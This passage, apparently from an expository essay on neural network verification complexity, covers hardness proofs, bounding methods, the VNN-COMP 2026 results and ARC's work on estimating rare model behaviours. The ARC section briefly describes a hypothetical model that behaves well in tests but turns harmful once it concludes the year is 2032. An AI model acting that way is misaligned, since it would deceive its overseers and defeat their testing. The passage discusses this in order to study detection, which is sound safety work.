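Each spike takes three hidden neurons, and the neurons for all the spikes fit in one layer. If soup, fish and tart all go together, the input (1, 4, 13) produces an output of 6. Conversely, an output above 5 requires all six functions to be positive. Each input is then within 1/8 of a dish's number, so each sum of two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum for that pair of dishes. Different pairs have different whole-number sums, so a pair's function can be positive only if the two dishes go together. The maximum output is therefore 6 if a good menu exists and at most 5 if none does.

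The number of inputs equals the number of courses, however many dishes the cook can choose from. An algorithm for the reachability question whose exponent grew more slowly than d would therefore find cliques faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. Listing the regions is close to the best possible method in the sense that, if the hypothesis holds, any method's exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. The hypothesis still allows a method that takes about n to the power d/10 steps, which for 20 inputs and 100 neurons would be 10,000 steps instead of 10⁴⁰.

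More hidden layers make the problem harder in a second sense. Theorists believe that each of the classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on contains harder problems than the one before. For example, it is W[2]-complete to decide whether a social network has k members such that everyone else is friends with at least one of them. Froese and colleagues prove that, for networks with h hidden layers, deciding whether the output can be positive is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs (W[ℓ − 1]-hard in their notation). If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one input. Their proof, like that of Bournez and colleagues, encodes all the choices in one number and uses successive layers to decode them.

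### Questions that stay easy

The reachability question is in P if both the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers are fixed. Some other questions are easy for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs, including whether the output is 0 everywhere. Each neuron in such a network puts a crease in the output along an entire flat surface, and only neurons with the same surface can cancel it. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂) − ½ max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂) is always 0. An algorithm can therefore group the neurons by surface and check each group. The same method decides whether the output is a convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. Both questions become NP-hard with two hidden layers, because the second layer can cut off everything below a threshold and leave either a small bump somewhere or nothing.

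In the paper that used the Positive Cut problem, Froese and colleagues also prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a single ReLU layer always gives different inputs different outputs. However, they give an algorithm that decides this in time about (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. The algorithm searches for a region where the active neurons carry too little information to recover the input. At each step, it finds at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active, and tries only those. It needs at most d such steps. For five inputs, (d + 1)ᵈ is 7,776 however many neurons the layer has. Under the usual conjectures, adding a second hidden layer again makes the problem fixed-parameter intractable.

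Engineers can also choose a network that is easy to analyse. In an input-convex network, every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, which makes the output a convex function of the input. A single linear program finds the smallest output by replacing each hidden neuron with an unknown that must be at least 0 and at least the neuron's weighted sum. Making an unknown larger than necessary never lowers the output, so the minimum can be reached with every unknown equal to its neuron's true value.

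Finding the largest output of an input-convex network is still hard. The bus network from the previous section is input-convex if every two pupils quarrel, since all the scores are then positive. For inputs between 0 and 1, its largest output is the highest total score of separated pairs across all possible divisions of the class. Finding this total is an NP-hard problem called Max Cut. An engineer could therefore quickly prove that an input-convex network's output never falls below a threshold, but might be unable to prove that it never rises above one.

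### Approximate answers

An estimate of the maximum output would be enough for many purposes, but approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard, even for one hidden layer. An algorithm approximates a positive maximum within a factor of c if its answer is never more than the maximum and never less than the maximum divided by c. To see why this is hard, suppose we subtract 5 from the output of the menu network. The maximum is now 1 if a good menu exists and at most 0 if none does. Even an algorithm that is only accurate to within a factor of a million must give a positive answer in the first case and not in the second, so the cook could use it to find out whether a good menu exists.

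This argument depends on where zero lies. Before the subtraction, the two possibilities were 6 and at most 5, which an estimate that was 20% too low could not have separated. Bournez and colleagues avoid this weakness for narrow networks. They modify their width-4 network so that its output on a valid code is the number of conditions that the code breaks. If every code breaks many conditions, the modified network's minimum over all inputs from 0 to 1 is also large. For m conditions, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum of 0 from a minimum just below m/8. With 800 conditions, an algorithm would only have to tell 0 from nearly 100.

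The fraction 1/8 comes from Johan Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT. A condition on three different variables fails for one of their eight combinations of values, so a random assignment violates an eighth of the conditions on average. Running the network on random valid codes will therefore soon produce an output of about m/8 or less. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell from the weights whether the true minimum is 0 or close to m/8.

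The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If it is small, small changes to a picture can't change the network's score by much. For a ReLU network, it equals the steepest slope in any linear region. The earlier two-neuron network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and output h₁ − 2h₂, has a slope of 0, 1 or −1 in each input. Its constant is 2 if we measure a change in the input by the larger of the changes in x₁ and x₂, because increasing both inputs by 0.1 can change the output by 0.2. The constant is 1 if we use the sum of the two changes instead.

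Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers (three or more layers by their count, which includes the output layer), approximating it within any factor is also NP-hard. Adding a final ReLU to the shifted menu network makes the output 0 everywhere if no good menu exists and leaves a bump if one does. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 if there is no good menu and positive otherwise, so approximating it within any factor would determine whether a good menu exists.

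The difficulty of computing the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network depends on how the size of an input change is measured. If the size is the sum of the changes in the separate inputs, the steepest slope is always in the direction of a single input. Each of the d inputs can go up or down, so 2d linear programs find the constant in polynomial time. If the size is the largest of the separate changes, the steepest slope could be in the direction of any combination of ups and downs, so the algorithm takes 2ᵈ linear programs. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d, and 20 inputs take about a million linear programs, which is feasible.

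Approximation helps in at least one case, that of input-convex networks with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues describe a randomized algorithm that first replaces the n neurons with a smaller set that has nearly the same slopes. For a relative error of ε, the smaller set has roughly (d log d)/ε² neurons, so the number of regions to check does not depend on n.

### Cheap bounds that may be loose

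An upper bound on the maximum is weaker than an approximation because it can be any distance above the maximum, though never below it. Such bounds take little computation and are often enough for a proof. For example, a bound of 2 proves that an output never reaches 3, whether the true maximum is 1.9 or 0.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. In the two-neuron network, let both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

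- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ also lies between 0 and 2.
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- h₁ − 2h₂ lies between 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

Computing these bounds takes about as much work as two forward passes. The bounds are correct but loose, since the output stays between 0 and 1. The upper bound of 2 combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, which can't happen together because h₁ = 2 requires both inputs to be 1, and then h₂ is also 1. The method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs, so it can't prove that the output stays below 3/2, which we proved earlier by checking the three possible activation patterns.

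The error can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose we double the output of this network and feed the result into another copy in place of x₁ + x₂. The true output still lies between 0 and 1, but the upper bound from intervals is now 4. With 20 copies in a row, the upper bound is more than a million, although the true maximum is still 1.

A convex relaxation keeps more information about how neurons depend on one another. It replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities that its true output always satisfies, and one linear program then bounds the output of the whole network. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum t lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0, at least t and at most (t + 1)/2. In the two-neuron network, s = x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ = s and the network's output is s − 2h₂. Since h₂ ≥ 0, the output is at most s, and since h₂ ≥ s − 1, it is also at most s − 2(s − 1)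 = 2 − s. The average of these two bounds is 1, so the output is at most 1, which is the exact maximum.

For the guest-list network, the same relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 on the output for every formula, even though the true minimum is at least 1 when the formula has no solution. The network adds a penalty of x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x that isn't 0 or 1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows the ReLU to output anything up to x, so the penalty can be 0 for every x. If every input is ½, all the condition neurons output 0 as well.

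Other relaxations may do better on this network, but unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method with correct lower bounds fails in this way on some formulas. Such a method would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time if it gave a positive lower bound for every formula without a solution. When a bound is too loose to prove that a network is safe, the engineer still does not know whether a dangerous input exists.

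### Weights known only within tolerances

All of these results assume that the analyst knows the weights exactly. A network on an analog chip has weights that vary slightly, and radiation or a deliberate attack can alter weights in a computer's memory. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied the case where each weight can be anywhere in a given range. The question is whether some choice of weights and some allowed input produce a given output. (In Wurm's definition every neuron applies an activation function, including those in the output layer, so the outputs of his ReLU networks are never negative.)

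This question is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. The question is ∃ℝ-complete even if every neuron outputs only its weighted sum. One linear program is enough for such a network when the weights are known. When they are unknown, an input that passes through weights u and then v is multiplied by uv, and a product of two unknowns is not linear.

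Wurm's reduction uses systems with only two kinds of equation, a + b = c and ab = 1. Even these can force irrational solutions. For example, v + v = u and uv = 1 have the positive solution u = √2 and v = 1/√2. When the weights are known, an activation pattern is a short proof of a yes answer, but a list of weights is not obviously one here because the weights may be irrational. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the range for each weight is very narrow. The analyst must consider every combination of weights in the ranges, whereas adding random noise to the weights once leaves a single network to analyse.

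Interval bounds are easy to extend to such tolerances. If every weight in the two-neuron network can be off by up to 1%, then h₁ is at most 2 × 1.01 = 2.02, and the upper bound on the output rises from 2 to 2.02 × 1.01, or about 2.04.

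## How hard trained networks are for working verifiers

The hard networks in the previous sections were all built by hand from formulas, graphs or menus. The theorems about them don't rule out a program that is fast on nearly every network that training produces. Researchers have held a yearly competition since 2020 to test how close they are to such a program.

The strongest entrants are complete verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a counterexample (an allowed input that makes the claim false) or proves that there is none. A program that only computes bounds is incomplete, because a loose bound can fail to settle whether the claim is true.

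### Splitting until the bounds are tight enough

Most of the leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound. To check a claim such as "the output stays below 3/2", a typical one works as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample by starting from an allowed input and repeatedly moving it in the direction that raises the output fastest.
2. Compute an upper bound on the output over all allowed inputs, using intervals or a relaxation. If the bound is below 3/2, the claim is true.
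3. Otherwise, pick an undecided ReLU, meaning one that could be active or inactive as far as the bounds show. Split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron's weighted sum at least 0 and one with it at most 0.
4. Compute a new bound for each case. Close the cases whose bound is below 3/2 and split the others again.
5. Stop with a proof when every case is closed, or with a counterexample as soon as one turns up.

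The procedure always ends because there are finitely many ReLUs. When a case has no undecided ReLUs left, the output is linear and a linear program finds its exact maximum.

One example is the network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and output h₁ − 2h₂. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The first neuron's weighted sum is never negative, so only the second neuron is undecided. The output is x₁ + x₂ if that neuron is inactive and 2 − x₁ − x₂ if it is active, and it is at most 1 in both cases. One split therefore proves the claim. If the claim had been that the output stays below 0.9, the inactive case would have produced the counterexample (1, 0).

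The guest-list network shows why the procedure can take so long. Suppose we want to prove that its output never falls below ½, which is true if no guest list meets every condition. The relaxation gave a lower bound of 0 because it allowed each guest's penalty to be 0. Splitting on Ann's penalty neuron, max(0, 2x₁ − 1), separates the inputs with x₁ ≤ ½ from those with x₁ ≥ ½ and makes her penalty exact in both cases. Once the verifier has split on all three guests in a condition, the bound rises to at least 1 in the case where each guest is on the wrong side of ½, which closes that case. The verifier is then searching like a simple SAT solver, which tries values for one variable at a time and backs up when a condition fails. With n variables, it may have to close up to 2ⁿ cases.

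For small networks, some verifiers leave the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Suppose an undecided neuron has a weighted sum z between L and U. The verifier adds an unknown a that must be 0 or 1, and requires the neuron's output y to satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua and y ≤ z − L(1 − a). These inequalities force y = z when a is 1 and y = 0 when a is 0. If a could be any number from 0 to 1, they would give the relaxation from the previous section.

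### The 2026 competition

The latest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Eleven teams entered, up from eight in the previous round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. The programs ran on rented machines of equal cost, and most used a single graphics processor. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

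The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with fast relaxations that it tightens as it runs. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
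|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
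| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The 94% depends on which problems were included, so it does not show how often a verifier succeeds on trained networks in general. Almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the figure is 91%. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets leave out problems that a simple bound could settle.

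Verifiers have become much faster on the aircraft networks. When Katz and colleagues studied these networks in 2017, some problems took days and others never finished. Three programs now solve all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

Four programs also solved every network built from a 3-SAT formula. The formulas were random and had at most 100 variables, and most formulas of that size are easy to solve, so this result is consistent with the hardness theorem.

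The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every claim about it, though some of those claims allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are harder partly because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so fixing each ReLU as active or inactive doesn't make the output linear.

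The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other program reported more than 123. ACT's result needs independent checking because the proposers had removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "true" might also have scored 100%. The organizers also penalized ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

Even these transformers are simplified, with two or three layers each. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 2 million times as many as either transformer and over 1,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Some newer language models have more than a trillion. Nothing in the competition comes close to verifying a claim about models this large.

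On the traffic-sign networks, the programs found counterexamples but did not prove any claims. These networks round many of their internal values to 1 or −1, so their outputs jump instead of changing continuously. Some of the nine problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved may also have counterexamples.

A verifier's proof is also only as reliable as the verifier's code. One set of problems had hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN got one of these problems wrong. This was its only wrong answer in the main track. The organizers' long-term goal is to require every verifier to output a proof that others can check. As we saw with Reluplex, such a proof may have to cover a huge number of cases.

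### Searching with forward passes alone

One entrant, SobolBox, runs the networks without inspecting their internals. It tries inputs spread evenly over the allowed region, then searches near those with the most extreme outputs.

SobolBox found counterexamples for 355 problems in 11 sets, and α,β-CROWN found them for 827 in the same sets. Most of the difference comes from the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and a 20-second limit. SobolBox found 203 counterexamples for them, and α,β-CROWN found 662. In the other ten sets, SobolBox found 152 and α,β-CROWN found 165. Those totals include 42 and 47, respectively, for the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs.

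SobolBox was much better at finding counterexamples than at proving that none exist. It found satisfying assignments for 49 of the 50 networks whose formulas have one, but proved none of the claims for the 50 whose formulas have none. α,β-CROWN proved all 50. In some other sets, SobolBox reports that a claim is true if its search finds no violation. It was right 204 times and lost points on two problems, but its author calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", since a violation could lie between the inputs it tried.

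Splitting matters much more for proofs than for finding counterexamples. SuperSimple, an entry designed as a baseline, doesn't split. It uses the network's weights to guide its search for counterexamples and then computes bounds once. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It also gave 14 wrong or incomplete answers.

### Why small neighbourhoods help

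Many claims in the competition concern tiny changes to one input. In the transformer problems, for instance, each colour value in a picture can change by at most 1/255 of its range. Suppose a neuron in the first layer of an image classifier has 100 weights with an average size of 0.1. Such a change moves its weighted sum by at most 100 × 0.1/255, or about 0.04. The neuron is undecided only if its weighted sum for the original picture is within 0.04 of zero.

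A verifier has to split only on undecided neurons. If a network has a million neurons and just 20 are undecided, there are at most about a million cases. However, changes can build up from layer to layer, so bounds are usually looser deep in a network and more neurons are undecided there.

Froese and colleagues proved that verification can be hard in a neighbourhood of any size. In their bus network, all the neurons switch between active and inactive exactly at the centre of the neighbourhood, so shrinking the neighbourhood leaves them all undecided. There is no obvious reason why training would align a network's neurons this way around a typical picture.

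Networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of undecided neurons, depending on their weights. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z is always positive, so the neuron outputs z. We can replace it with max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z) + c, which also equals z. If z can be on either side of c, both new neurons are undecided. The competition included networks that had been made harder to verify by a program called ReluSplitter, which turns decided neurons into undecided ones without changing what the network computes. The two best programs still solved all 120 problems in this set, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 78%.

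Someone predicting an agent's choice will often care about a wider range of inputs, such as every way of describing Newcomb's problem. The closest thing to this in the competition is the sentence classifiers, some of which detect whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. The proposers turned each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them. The claim that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, so the counterexamples may not be anything a user could type.

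### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training rewards a network both for answering correctly on each training picture and for having bounds that prove its answers correct on every picture close to that one.

Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained this way. For each of 10,000 test pictures per network, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to decide whether the network classifies the picture correctly after every allowed change. The table shows the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object:

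| Largest change to each colour value | Network | Correct on the original picture | Proved correct after any allowed change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Across all six networks, the verifier decided 95% of the 60,000 cases. This is better evidence about typical difficulty than the scores in the main track, because nobody had removed the easy pictures. The 2,994 undecided cases took a total of about 35 days of computing time.

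Because of these failures, the results don't show whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust. The wide network classifies between 60.3% and 74.6% of pictures correctly under every change of up to 2/255, depending on the undecided cases. For the standard network, the share is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

The networks trained for changes of 8/255 had far fewer undecided cases, even though they were verified over larger neighbourhoods. This is probably because training has to find a simpler function to keep the bounds tight over a larger neighbourhood. These networks are also less accurate, at about 57% compared with 84%. None of the six networks had ordinary training, so the comparison doesn't show how much certified training helps overall.

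The proposer chose 60 cases for the competition to cover a wide range of difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

### Adding noise to the weights

Hard networks might also be fragile, which is another possible reason for optimism. The networks in hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights, whereas training is noisy. If small random errors in the weights made every hard network easy to verify, the worst case would hardly matter in practice.

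Computer scientists test this kind of idea with smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the hardest problem it can, random noise alters every number in it, and the analysis averages the running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis helped explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, even though it takes exponential time on some of them.

Mojtaba Soltanalian applies the method to verification in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a technical report from July 2026. He adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias in networks whose weights are mostly between ⅓ and 1 in size. He proves that no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every network unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial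 time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. Most theorists believe that it doesn't contain NP.

The proof needs a network whose two possible answers can still be told apart when its weights are noisy. Our guest-list network doesn't work because the gap between its answers stays the same size however long the formula is, so with enough conditions, the combined noise in the weights could exceed the gap. Soltanalian instead builds a network whose gap grows in proportion to the number of conditions, m. It has one hidden layer, with four neurons for each condition and one extra neuron for technical reasons. Each condition adds 1/3 to the output if the input meets it and 0 if not, and inputs between 0 and 1 never produce a higher output than the nearest assignment of 0s and 1s.

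By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the conditions. With 6,000 conditions, the network's maximum output is 2,000 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1,800 for the other kind. The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 1,900, so the margin is at least 100 on either side.

The noise affects up to about 84,000 weights and biases. The proof bounds their total effect by assuming that all of their errors push the output in the same direction. This bound averages only about 52 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. Both the margin and the bound grow in proportion to m, so the answer stays the same however large the network is, except with probability at most e to the power −m/8.

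A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomized method for an NP-hard problem:

1. Turn the formula into a network.
2. Add the noise to the network's weights and biases.
3. Run the verifier, and stop it if it takes more than 100 times its expected time.
4. If the verifier finds that the output can exceed the threshold, answer that the formula can be satisfied.

The noise changes the answer with probability below 0.1%, and the time limit and the imperfect sampling of the noise add at most 1% each, so the method is almost always right.

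Soltanalian also compared growing and fixed gaps on networks made from up to 128 copies of a small block. He measured the noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the answer half the time. As the number of copies grew, this level stayed at about 0.0011 with a growing gap but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 with a fixed gap.

The report has a single author, who says he made substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. The main argument is short enough for a specialist to check by hand.

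The theorem removes one reason to expect verification to be easy, but it is still a worst-case result. A slightly noisy copy of a network designed to be hard to verify is not a typical trained network, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms that rely on a fixed number of inputs, a small number of undecided neurons or margins that training creates.

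## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

One counterexample from a verifier proves that a behaviour is possible, but the behaviour may be too rare to matter. Likewise, if an agent takes both boxes in only one out of a million versions of Newcomb's problem, a being that always predicts the agent will take only one box will almost never be wrong.

How often a behaviour occurs depends on the input distribution, the rule for choosing inputs at random. The frequency of a behaviour is the probability p that an input drawn from this distribution triggers it. For language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) defines it as the probability that the model outputs a given token (a word or part of a word) when its input text is drawn from a given distribution. The simplest distribution for n yes-or-no features makes all 2ⁿ inputs equally likely,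 so p is the number of inputs that trigger the behaviour divided by 2ⁿ.

### Exact frequencies

The guest-list network shows why computing p exactly is hard. If every input is 0 or 1, the network outputs 0 for each guest list that meets all the host's conditions and at least 1 for every other list. With the host's three conditions, five of the eight lists are acceptable, so the frequency of the output 0 is 5/8. For a formula with n variables, multiplying the frequency by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting those assignments is the standard #P-complete problem, so computing the frequency exactly is #P-hard. The same argument works for the narrow networks of Bournez and colleagues if the input must be a valid code. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for exact counting would make every problem in NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ solvable in polynomial time.

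Frequencies can be hard to compute even when the reachability question is trivial. For example, a single neuron can add up the weights of the possessions in a traveller's suitcase, and the network can answer yes if the total is within the limit. The frequency of yes then reveals how many selections fit, which is the #P-complete packing problem from the first section. (This requires possessions whose weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a table of how many selections reach each total gives the answer quickly.)

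The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. With 100 features, changing the network's output on a single input changes p by about 10⁻³⁰, and an exact method must detect that change. Even deciding whether a network outputs yes on more than half of its inputs is essentially as hard as counting, because the answer can depend on one input. Hardly anyone who asks how often a network does something needs that much precision.

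### What sampling costs

To estimate p by sampling, we draw N random inputs, run the network on each, and take the fraction that trigger the behaviour. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that this fraction is off by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nt²). For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and the bound must be no more than 0.05, which gives

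N ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,400.

This formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so the same 18,400 runs are enough whether the network has three features or 100. This is consistent with #P-hardness because the estimate only has to be close, and it may miss by more than the allowed error one time in 20. Reducing the error to a tenth of a percentage point takes 100 times as many runs, or about 1.84 million.

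Predicting which of two choices an agent makes more often usually takes relatively few runs. If an agent takes both boxes in 30% of the versions of Newcomb's problem, the majority choice in 50 random runs will be to take one box with a probability of at least 98%. The predictor would need a huge number of runs only if the agent were almost evenly split between the two choices.

Sampling is much worse at ruling out rare behaviours. A network that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes N random tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, this probability falls to 5% after about three million tests, so an engineer needs that many tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion tests.

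The additive error of an estimate is its distance from the true rate p, and the relative error is that distance divided by p. If p is one in a million, an estimate of 0 has a tiny additive error but a relative error of 100%. Getting within 10% of p with 95% confidence takes roughly 384(1 − p)/p runs. That is 384 runs if p is one half, 38,000 if it is 1%, and 384 million if it is one in a million.

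Inspecting the weights can't guarantee a small relative error for every network either. A guest-list network with 100 variables might output 0 for exactly one assignment or for none. An estimate that was always within some fixed factor of p would have to be positive in the first case and 0 in the second, so it would solve 3-SAT. Unless NP ⊆ BPP, no polynomial-time method can do this, even if it makes random choices. This leaves open whether some method can estimate rare frequencies in typical networks, or can reach a given additive error with less computation than sampling.

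### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is looking for such methods because it worries that an AI system could behave well in every test but disastrously in some rare situation. In a talk about this work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to fool the model with invented news articles from 2032.

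ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how the weights could help. Suppose we can tell from them that a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. A few million runs that keep track of the three conditions would give a rough estimate.

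Multiplying the probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. For example, consider a circuit that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half holds for a quarter of all inputs, so multiplying gives 1/16. The true frequency is 1/8, because both halves depend on x₂. A method that multiplies probabilities must account for such dependencies.

ARC conjectures that information about a network's structure always makes it possible to estimate the network's average output over random inputs as well as sampling does. It calls this the matching sampling principle. If a network M outputs 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, its average output is the behaviour's frequency. The algorithm that makes the estimate, called the estimator, receives M's weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation π. The explanation is a string of bits that describes the structure of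 the weights, and its length is at most a constant multiple of theirs. It is meant for the estimator, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it.

In its first version, the principle claims that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, that together meet three conditions for every ε:

1. The estimator takes at most a constant multiple of Time(M)/ε², where Time(M) is the time for one forward pass.
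2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces the average from the structure of the network instead of generalizing from samples.

The limits on time and error come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes time Time(M)/ε² and gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. For ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs.

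This version has a loophole, since the explanation could just state the average. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, called the context. The same explanation is used for all contexts, and the estimator must be accurate on average over random contexts. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the context could be the sums of money in the boxes, and the random input could be the wording of the offer. If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, one for each context, which is too many to list in an explanation of the permitted length. ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context, because a context could be a program with a complicated structure that the explanation doesn't cover.

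A suitable explanation might exist but be impossible to find, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. In this version, a training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and a second algorithm uses the same seed to produce the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The second algorithm could follow the training step by step and record each piece of structure as it appears. The estimator must then be accurate on average over seeds as well as contexts. If finding the explanation takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

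ARC has not proved either version, and it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The missing definition is a serious gap because random sampling satisfies the limits on time and error on average, so the principle would be almost trivial without the third condition. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method never relies on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. Suppose an analysis of a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because the structural analysis gives no reason to predict the same output on the other inputs. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can return 1.

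ARC uses another example to argue that structure can make up for not generalizing. A circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. An estimator that exploits this structure can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it would do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, but it hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

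### Passing a distribution through a network

The strongest evidence for the principle comes from networks with random weights, where there is no learned structure to explain. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of such networks without making a single forward pass. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.)

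For example, a single neuron might output max(0, z), where z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. A standard formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 1%.

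The next layer is more complicated, because the outputs of ReLUs don't follow a bell curve and neurons that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution of each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means. The second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a multidimensional bell curve, for which they are all 0. The method, called cumulant propagation, works as follows:

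1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial that is close to it for typical values of the weighted sum. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
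4. After the last layer, return the means.

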